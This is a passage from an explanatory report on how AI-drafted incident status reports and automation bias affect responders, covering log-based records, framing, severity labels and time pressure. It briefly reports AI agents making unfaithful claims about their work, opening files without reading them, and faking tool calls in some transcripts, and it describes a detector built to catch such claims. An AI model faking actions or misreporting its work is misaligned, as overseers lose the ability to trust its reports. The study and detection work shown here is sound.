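| Single agent | +24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety document | +15.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 |

One of the eight programmers served as the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, a lead or a document alone gave inconsistent results, and the combination was again the most reliable. Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than the single agent on this task, so a team's behavior on one task does not reliably predict its behavior on another.

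These teams were building software without time pressure, and the researchers tested only Claude models. But the arrangement would be easy to copy in an incident. If one agent restarts the database and another rolls back the deployment, a third agent or a person can be responsible for making a test payment and have the authority to reopen either repair if the payment fails.

### Building the record from system logs

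An organization can have other software record an agent's work instead of relying on the agent's memory of it. The program that runs the agent's commands can save each one with its time, target and result, while the deployment system records which version is running on each server. The report then starts from those records. Yang and colleagues propose listing, with each claim, the version it concerns, the conditions of any test, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. For the checkout incident, the report might read, "Rollback finished on six of eight servers at 14:12. No test payment has been made yet." This is less reassuring than "checkout is healthy," but the manager can see what to ask for next.

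Software can also check a finished report against the logs. Yang and colleagues built such a detector with GPT-6 Astra. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The same model found only 60% when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The detector sometimes flagged harmless statements, such as a claim that installing a package had created a file that the installation normally creates. The researchers have not tested whether its warnings change what a reader decides.

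A log entry can be accurate and still mislead. The health check behind "deployed and healthy" did pass, and the entry became misleading only when the agent applied it to a version that was not yet running. Logs are also weak evidence that an agent read what it opened. In 18% of the runs in which Smyth and colleagues' agents opened every file, the agents read less than half of the lines. An entry showing that an agent opened the database log at 14:16 doesn't establish that it read the line about the lag.

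The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts from one incident. A log that the agent can edit is no more independent than the agent's own report, so the entries have to come from a system it cannot write to.

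## How wording, order and severity labels change a reader's judgment

A report can match the system logs in every sentence and still lead its reader to a poor decision. In the invented checkout incident, the draft began, "The 13:50 deployment caused checkout errors," but nobody had established that the deployment was the cause. The two replacements below match the incident channel as of 14:20.

- "Checkout errors have fallen from 8% to 3% since the rollback started, although a database lag that began at 13:40 is unexplained."
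- "A database lag that began at 13:40 is unexplained, and 3% of checkouts are still failing, down from 8% before the rollback started."

Framing means presenting the same facts in words or an order that favor one judgment. For example, a manager who reads a status report that opens with the rollback in progress will probably wait for it to finish, while one who reads a version that opens with the database problem is more likely to call a database engineer. Severity labels and verbs such as "caused" can have a similar effect.

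### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman gave the original demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as lives lost.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
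|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

In both versions, the certain option means 200 survivors and 400 deaths, and the gamble has the same average outcome. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

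They explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. As a simplified example, suppose that saving *x* people feels worth √*x* and losing *x* people feels like −√*x*. For lives saved, the certain option scores √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble scores 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the certain option seems better. For lives lost, the certain option scores −√400 = −20 and the gamble scores 2/3 × (−√600) ≈ −16.3, so the gamble seems less bad. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains.

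The two certain options also leave out different information. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, and some students may have taken it to mean that at least 200 would be saved.

A manager in an outage might face a similar choice between letting a rollback finish and switching to an untested backup database. The manager could be more inclined to wait after reading that 97% of checkouts work, and more inclined to risk the switch after reading that 3% fail. But status reports rarely offer two options with exact odds, so the effect could be much smaller than in the disease problem.

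Crisis professionals are susceptible too. In *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) gave a COVID-19 version of the problem to members of the public, government and nonprofit workers, and humanitarian crisis experts who averaged more than ten years' experience. The table shows how many chose the certain option.

| Group | Lives saved | Lives lost |
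|---|---|---|
| General public | 174 of 207 (84%) | 129 of 203 (64%) |
| Government and nonprofit workers | 18 of 23 (78%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Crisis experts | 9 of 12 (75%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

The wording made a difference of about 20 percentage points among the public and 53 among the experts, so these counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that framing affected the experts least. They tested whether the groups differed in how often they chose the certain option overall, not whether the wording affected one group less than another. With only 21 experts, the larger gap could easily be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that experience protected them from framing.

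People in all three groups rated themselves as less biased than others, but the experts showed this tendency significantly less than the public. They may therefore be more willing to accept a warning about how a report is worded.

### What the reader sees first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or explanation one is given. In the same survey, Paulus and colleagues asked people to estimate the average amount of COVID-19 funding the United Nations had allocated to each country. Some first saw the smallest real allocation, $60,000, and others saw the largest, $58 million. The public's average estimate was $30.3 million after the low figure and $87.7 million after the high one. The experts' averages were $11.4 million and $18.0 million.

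The experts' estimates look much less anchored, but only 19 experts answered, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The paper also lists the same average estimate, $11.42 million, for the experts and for the government and nonprofit workers who saw the low figure, so one of these may be a copying error. An early death toll or error rate could still keep a reader's later estimates too close to it, even after better figures arrive.

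The order of a list can also affect what people do with it. According to *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios*, Feenberg and colleagues found that people were 30% more likely to cite research papers that came first in an email announcement. Those readers could ignore most of the list, just as a busy manager may ignore most of a long report.

The best-known example of a badly ordered report is a human-written one from the space shuttle Columbia's last flight. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage and presented their analysis on slides. Sixteen days after launch, the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines one of the slides in detail.

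The slide's title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration." Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose analysis the board published, pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models. A manager could easily take it to mean that the real damage would be less than predicted. The most important fact was at the bottom, where the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3. By these figures, the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the data behind the damage estimate, though later analysis reduced this to 400 times.

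Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models." That would have required no new facts, only moving the last line to the top and stating the obvious conclusion. Tufte also criticized one slide for using "significant" and "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a barely detectable effect to damage that would kill the crew.

The board thought it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that lives were at risk, but it did not blame the slide alone. The briefing had taken 40 minutes, but the mission's managers discussed the subject for only three, and recordings show their leader rushing to conclude that there was no safety problem. Spaceflight Now reports that the board also counted three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. If the managers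 had already made up their minds, a better slide might have made no difference.

### Severity labels

Many organizations give each incident a severity level, for example from SEV1 (most serious) to SEV4 (least serious). Readers often see the level before the report, and some never open the report because the level is low.

NASA used similar labels. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, before the accident, managers had come to treat foam loss as a "turnaround" problem, a matter of maintenance between flights, rather than a threat to the shuttle in flight. Staff also entered foam strikes in the problem-tracking database only if someone had declared them "In-Flight Anomalies," so an engineer who searched it for a trend would have found fewer strikes than there had been.

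A low severity label can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would raise it. When managers refused to request images of Columbia, engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board wrote that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since a safe organization would have required proof that the shuttle was unharmed.

The same thing could happen in the checkout incident. Suppose the draft labels it SEV3 because only 3% of checkouts are failing. At that level, nobody calls the database team or finds out why the European data stopped. If European customers can't pay at all, the incident should have a higher level, but nobody who could discover this is working on it.

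Columbia is a single case, and nobody can know what the managers would have done with a different label. The closest experiments used alarms colored by priority, and the colors seemed to help operators when there were many alarms. Those experiments did not examine what happens when a serious alarm is labeled low priority, which is the danger when a person or a model chooses the label in the first few minutes.

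### "Caused" and "resolved"

Small differences between verbs can commit a report to much more than the evidence supports.

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence in the channel at 14:20 |
|---|---|---|
| "Errors fell after the rollback started." | The order of events | Error rates at 14:02 and 14:18, rollback at 14:09 |
| "The deployment caused the errors." | A cause | An engineer's question and the order of events |
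| "The rollback resolved the errors." | A cause, and that the problem is over | None that it is over, since 3% of checkouts still fail |

"Resolved" is the most likely of the three to stop work, because a manager who reads it may send everyone home. "Caused" has a narrower effect, since it doesn't imply that the incident is over. Even the first wording may lead readers to assume the rollback worked, so a careful writer would mention the database lag next to it.

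Models can recognize weak evidence for a cause and still write as if it were strong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on six business scenarios about companies' use of AI and their results. Each scenario included a correlation, but the evidence was too weak to establish causation. To count as cautious, an answer had to acknowledge this, name a specific problem, such as a missing comparison group, and propose a further check.

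With prompts for academic scrutiny, 91.7% to 100% of answers were cautious, depending on the model, compared with only 6.7% to 18.3% with prompts for practical advice about the same numbers. Among answers to the practical prompts for concrete recommendations or for reasons to support a decision, just one in 200 was cautious.

Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical answers "from the perspective of causal relationships." This one-sentence request raised the rate to between 71.4% and 100%. The models evidently could identify the problem but usually didn't mention it when asked for advice.

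A request for a status report is also practical, so a drafting tool may have the same weakness, and a second prompt would be easy to try. But the study's standard was demanding, and an answer could fail it without making a false claim about a cause. The right response in all six scenarios was to withhold judgment, so the study can't show whether the extra sentence would also make a model treat a cause as uncertain when engineers had firmly established it, which could delay a repair.

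### How often machine summaries change the framing

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a summary's sentiment label differed from its source's. Four models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and another model labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

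They also split each source into thirds and used embeddings to measure how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as favoring the beginning if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle third.

| Model | Changed framing, reviews | Changed framing, interviews | Favored the beginning, reviews | Favored the beginning, interviews |
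|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

Summaries rarely turned negative text positive or positive text negative. For interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral (8.9% to 13.1% of summaries), followed by neutral to negative (7.3% to 8.6%). During an incident, a neutral summary of an alarming message would usually be more dangerous than an alarming summary of a neutral one, because it could delay a response. Some of the changes may be errors by the labeling model.

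All four models were small or old even in 2025. The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), covers more models and gives higher averages. On average, the models changed the framing in 26.42% of cases and favored early text in 10.12%. Even its newer models are well behind those that companies now use for drafting. The researchers tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and situation.

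Sentiment is a crude measure, since a summary can slant the facts without becoming more positive or negative overall. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for any wording or selection that favored one interpretation. In one example, a person summarized a BBC article by listing the meats that a study found in South African burgers and sausages. A model instead wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal," which also fits the facts but adds a judgment.

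Pastorino and Moosavi analyzed 15,499 single-sentence summaries from 27 systems. Three language models voted on whether each summary was framed, and the researchers corrected the votes using 320 summaries that experts had labeled. Experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed as neutral. The estimated rate for a system is therefore

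*FR* = 0.778 × (share voted "framed") + 0.163 × (share voted "not framed")

By this measure, people framed 31% of their summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics. Larger models such as GPT-4 often exceeded both figures. Systems with extra training on this kind of summary had lower rates, so a company could probably reduce framing by training a model on neutral incident reports. An engineer's summary may also be slanted, since people framed many of theirs.

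A model may also weaken the opinion a writer expresses. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote without one (p = 0.017). If the heavy users chose to rely on the model, they may have had weaker opinions from the start. Still, an engineer who asks a model to polish an urgent warning should check that the result still sounds urgent.

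### Whether changed wording changes decisions

A change in a text matters only if it changes what readers do, and there is much less evidence that it does. None of that evidence comes from responders who read AI-drafted reports during a live incident.

The clearest experiment, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, is about shopping. Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original product reviews or machine summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the researchers describe it as "32% more likely." They chose summaries that changed the reviews drastically, such as from negative to positive, so a typical summary would have a smaller effect. The participants also had no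 money at stake.

Default chatbot summaries, which nobody had chosen for their slant, had a much weaker effect in a study of political opinions. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, readers' average score was 3.47 after a Wikipedia text and 3.57 after a default summary, which is slightly more liberal. The study measured attitudes, and it is unclear whether such a small change would affect any decision.

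The closest evidence for crisis work comes from a workshop that Paulus, Fathi and colleagues held in 2020 with 24 participants, 21 of them experienced, and reported in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (2022). In three groups, analysts spent two and a half hours preparing maps and other reports on an invented epidemic. Decision-makers then joined them and had an hour to decide where to put treatment centers.

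The researchers split the case numbers for the worst-hit district in each country among the analysts. In one country, that district had 310 cases over four months, but an analyst who received only the first month's figures saw five, fewer than in any other district. Analysts in all three groups noticed that their data differed, but no group combined it correctly, and each based its reports on one member's incomplete file.

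The decision-makers asked whether the data was trustworthy and learned of the problem from analysts, but they still used the incomplete numbers to place the treatment centers. One explained, "Indecision kills." The fault was in the data more than in the wording, but the decision-makers' behavior suggests that a general warning may not stop people from following a report. No group worked with complete maps, so the workshop can't show how much the faulty maps changed the decisions.

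Participants could then request more datasets, some supporting their choice of priority district and some opposing it. The 17 whose answers the researchers analyzed requested an average of 2.94 supporting and 1.82 opposing datasets (p = 0.011). This preference for information that agrees with existing beliefs, called confirmation bias, could make a misleading first report hard to correct, because readers would look mainly for evidence that it was right.

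The crisis experts in the 2022 survey had tended the other way. After deciding whether to help a company test a new technology, they requested an average of 1.67 articles against their decision and 1.38 in favor, though this difference was not statistically significant. The workshop participants may have been more attached to their decision because they had just spent an hour reaching it together. Training may help. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, reports an experiment with most of one European country's national risk analysts in which training reduced the bias. But those analysts' job is to forecast risks, and they usually have more time to look for opposing evidence than someone working during an outage.

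## Why responders act on wrong reports, and what time pressure adds

A slanted report can mislead its reader without containing a false statement. Responders also act on reports that are wrong, sometimes when evidence contradicting the report is on the same screen.

In the best-known demonstration, a flight simulation of an engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed this advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Mosier, Palmer and Degani, who reported the simulation in *Electronic Checklists* (1992), warned that software that tracks skipped items might solve some problems and create others.

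The percentages don't show how strong this evidence is. If each group had only four crews, they would mean three mistakes against one, which could easily be chance. The pilots also received a recommended action, whereas a status report usually describes a situation. "The 13:50 deployment caused checkout errors" contains no recommendation, but it makes leaving the database alone seem safe to the manager.

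### Four proposed causes

One explanation is that relying on the report saves effort. People tend to put no more thought into a decision than it seems to need, and a machine's answer lets them skip gathering and comparing evidence.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. The workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a single emissions figure "according to the AI," and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so they were no less accurate overall (68% against 66%).

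A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, perhaps because the bonus was small or because the workers were already trying. How easily they could recognize an error mattered much more. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were on the screen. A manager could check the "3%" in the checkout draft within seconds, but needs more knowledge to see that a fall in errors after a rollback doesn't prove that the deployment was at fault. Since every worker saw an AI figure, the study can't show how many of these errors they would have made without one.

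Divided attention is another possible cause. *Automation*, Skitka's report on NASA-funded research, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a moving target centered with a joystick while also watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

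| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance but led them to miss events that students without it almost never missed. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. An incident commander with a good drafting tool could likewise make better decisions on most days but occasionally miss something that a person reading the raw channel would have seen.

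But being busy can't be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as interpreting a heart tracing. Skitka also found no sign that the aid freed the students' attention. They steered no better with it and found the work just as difficult.

People may also believe that the machine knows better than they do. In the emissions study, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favorably missed more of its errors, even after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But people can also follow a machine without overestimating it. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they thought it was right about 82% of the time, below its actual rate of 94%.

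In that experiment, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but the correlations between estimated failures and errors are negative.) Students who believed that following the aid improved their accuracy made more errors.

How much people's belief in a computer's superiority matters may depend on how easily they can check its output. Jovchevski and colleagues describe earlier research by Skitka's group in which all the relevant information was readily available, and this belief strongly predicted whether people obeyed the computer. When the information was harder to obtain, attention and effort mattered more. A manager may miss the engineer's question about the deployment out of haste if it is three clicks away, but a manager who accepts the stated cause when the question is right beside the draft probably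 trusts the draft too much.

Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people follow a machine without looking at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they see that evidence and follow the machine anyway. In the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong. This looks like strong automation bias, but operators who think a missile is approaching may not have time to investigate, and Jovchevski and colleagues don't count a mistake as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it.

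Finally, people may feel that the decision is no longer entirely theirs. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (*r* = 0.44) and of commission (*r* = 0.66). An *r* of 0 means no correlation, and 1 means a perfect one. But they answered the question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

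Adding a colleague doesn't necessarily restore the sense of responsibility. In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of each kind as the students who flew alone. The second member also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so the result may not apply to a colleague whose only job is to check the machine.

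### Why a usually accurate aid can hide its errors

A more accurate drafting tool needs less checking, but the reader may be less likely to catch the errors it does make. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

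Responders act on wrong reports partly out of habit. If checking a draft takes two minutes and one draft in ten is wrong, a responder finds an error every 20 minutes of checking, on average. If only one in 100 is wrong, finding an error takes 200 minutes, and the checks begin to seem pointless. A security manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues predicted that people will skip a review because the tool has been working, then skip it again, until the model is making more and more decisions without anyone noticing. The manager had not measured this.

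The more accurate tool makes even a careful reader's job harder, because a larger share of the apparent mismatches between draft and evidence will be false alarms. In the invented example below, the reader notices something that looks wrong in 90% of incorrect drafts, but also in 5% of correct ones, perhaps because a chart is out of date.

| Out of 2,000 drafts (invented example) | 1 in 10 is wrong | 1 in 100 is wrong |
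|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts in which something looks wrong | 180 | 18 |
| Correct drafts in which something looks wrong | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that a suspicious draft is really wrong | 67% | 15% |

Two out of three suspicions are justified with the less accurate tool, but only about one in seven with the more accurate one. A responder who has learned that suspicions about the more accurate tool are usually unfounded may dismiss a justified one.

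The more accurate tool can still be the better choice. If responders ignored every suspicion about its drafts, they would act on all 20 of its wrong ones. They would miss just as many with the less accurate tool even if they followed up every suspicion, and they would also spend time investigating 270 drafts. But the better tool's advantage depends on how much harm its errors do, and it may be small if the 20 wrong drafts are about the most unusual and serious incidents.

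The emissions study tested for a simpler effect of early experience. The AI's first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Three examples may be too few to form a habit, especially for workers who check each figure as a separate task. On-call engineers may see hundreds of correct drafts before a seriously wrong one.

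### Expertise and realistic tasks

Many studies of automation bias use people who have no stake in the result. Ziadeh and Knoche's (2025) review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their jobs. Three studies in which experts did something close to their real work found only weak evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also had experts doing realistic tasks.

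These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the counts are approximate. The pattern is still a good reason not to apply an error rate from online workers directly to dispatchers. Someone paid by the task earns more by finishing quickly, while a dispatcher will be held accountable if the ambulance goes to the wrong street. Ziadeh and Knoche note, though, that most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict something uncertain, which also increases reliance on AI. The type of task could therefore explain some of the difference.

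Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shapes of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. A label described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

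Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct, members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9% of the time. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public switched to it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think that training in decision-making and AI may have helped the cadets, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds without a time limit. The public managed 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who can't identify the aircraft have little reason to defend their first answer. The researchers also adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but five practice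 rounds are a rough measure of skill. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

Neither group was significantly more likely to change its answers for an AI than for a human analyst, which gives little support to the idea that people defer to machines in particular. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the label described the adviser as well tested, while the label made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to the label is sensible if it is accurate, but the researchers had assigned it at random. If a company described a poor drafting tool as "extensively tested", the label might mislead the more attentive readers in particular.

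Experience doesn't always protect people from relying too much on automated tools. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a later study by Mosier's group in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In another study, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate when reading mammograms. A senior engineer may know more about what could be wrong with a status report, but may also have seen the tool be right more often.

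### What time pressure adds

The West Point study put everyone under time pressure, so it can't show what difference the pressure made. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who worked in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, with and without time pressure. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then did this again two weeks later with the help of an AI estimate. In each session they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

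The researchers measured reliance on the AI by how far people moved from their first estimate toward the AI's:

*R* = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

Here *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the person's final estimate. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate.

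| Result | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Mean reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments abandoned for the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Reliance rose significantly under the countdown (*p* = 0.017), but people did not abandon correct judgments more often. A judgment counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that a certain genetic test requires. Wrong advice changed about 7% of judgments in both conditions, though the resulting estimates were further from the truth under the countdown. With only 19 cases in each condition, Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant.

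Some of the measured reliance may not have come from the AI. People's estimates vary from day to day, and the formula counts any change as reliance, even one away from the AI's estimate. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how much people's answers change anyway. A separate analysis that took direction into account also found that people gave the AI more weight under time pressure (0.48, compared with 0.41 without it), so the increase is probably real.

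Relying more on a machine when hurried can also be sensible. If two estimates are independent and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's is

*w* = *e*² / (*e*² + *a*²)

where *e* is the typical size of the person's error and *a* is that of the AI's. As a rough illustration, suppose the AI's typical error equals the pathologists' error without a countdown, 13.6 points. The best weight is then 0.50. When the countdown raises their own error to 15.3, the best weight rises to 0.56. The shift that Rosbach and colleagues measured was about the same size. Pathologists who leaned on the AI in a hurry may therefore have been adapting reasonably to their own poorer estimates, at the cost of larger mistakes when the AI was badly wrong.

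This reasoning holds only if the advice stays accurate under time pressure. A status report drafted in the first minutes of an outage draws on less information than one drafted an hour later, so the AI may make more errors just when the responder does too. A responder who relies on the report as much as usual would then be relying on it too much.

Other experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. They also cite a study of AI predictions of students' performance, in which a time limit made it harder for people to move away from the AI's answer, and a study of consumer prices, in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. Accepting a number takes less time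 than producing one, but reading a paragraph of advice can take longer than making the decision without it. A dispatcher with five seconds might accept an address already on the screen and ignore a long summary of the call.

Responders do not necessarily take more care when more is at stake. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 online workers diagnosed a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI recommendation that was wrong for 12 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but would start to lose it if their accuracy fell below 90%.

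The high-stakes group took longer over decisions with AI support, but its diagnoses were no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong ones. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, and each extra standard deviation of decision time roughly tripled the odds. In the high-stakes group, extra time made almost no difference to those odds, because the estimated effects multiply to 3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99. Johnson nevertheless describes this group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

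Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgment or wanted to share responsibility for it. That would also explain why longer thought didn't help, since people can spend the extra time worrying about being wrong without finding new evidence. But the experiment supports this only weakly, because both groups rated the task as equally important. If the higher stakes did not feel higher, something else may have caused the difference.

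### How close these tasks are to reading a status report

None of these experiments asked people to act on a status report. The table shows what participants saw and whether they had already formed their own judgment.

| Study | What people received from the machine | Own answer first | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Alerts with instructions | No | 10 seconds to respond to a gauge |
| Beck and colleagues | One figure, labeled as the AI's | No | None |
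| Kahn and colleagues | A recommendation and a label about testing | Yes | 7 or 10 seconds |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A numerical estimate | Yes, two weeks earlier | 10 seconds for half of the images |
| Johnson | A recommended diagnosis | Yes, in an earlier round | None |

The emissions study is the closest match, because its participants checked a machine's statement against the source beside it. But they checked one figure at a time and knew that some might be wrong, whereas a manager reading a report has to notice which of several sentences needs checking.

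These differences could make the bias weaker or stronger in a real incident. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more prone to automation bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis. A report that describes an outage might be safer than one that ends with "continue the rollback." The bias could be stronger for a manager who joins an incident late and starts with the draft. The pathologists and cadets had their own answers to defend, but this manager has no earlier view, and Ziadeh and Knoche found that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view.

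Real incidents also bring fatigue, which a short online experiment can't reproduce. Ziadeh and Knoche note that when people search through text or images, tiredness can lead them to look only at what the AI has highlighted. An engineer six hours into an outage may read only the summary for the same reason.

Security practitioners have strong opinions about this but no measurements. The 25 people Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks presented to them. They thought heavy workloads and time pressure encouraged analysts to accept a model's output as a shortcut, and that exhausted analysts were less able to question it. They also feared that people feel less accountable when they share a decision with AI. One chief information security officer explained the worry by saying, "You don't get a second chance to patch the mistake." A few admitted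 that they did not always check the output.

Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. They would vary whether the model gave its reasoning, sources or confidence. Such a study could separate some of the causes that existing studies do not separate. Making sources easier to reach would be the obvious remedy if analysts accepted wrong output only when the evidence took effort to find, but it would help little if they accepted it even with the contradicting log entry open in front of them.

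## When a system should alert or escalate, and why correct alerts are ignored

Responders can also ignore correct output from a machine, especially alerts. A system that catches most cases of a rare problem usually raises many false alarms too, and people who keep checking and finding nothing may stop checking. Designers therefore have to choose how likely a problem must be before the software interrupts anyone.

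### When an alert is worth sending

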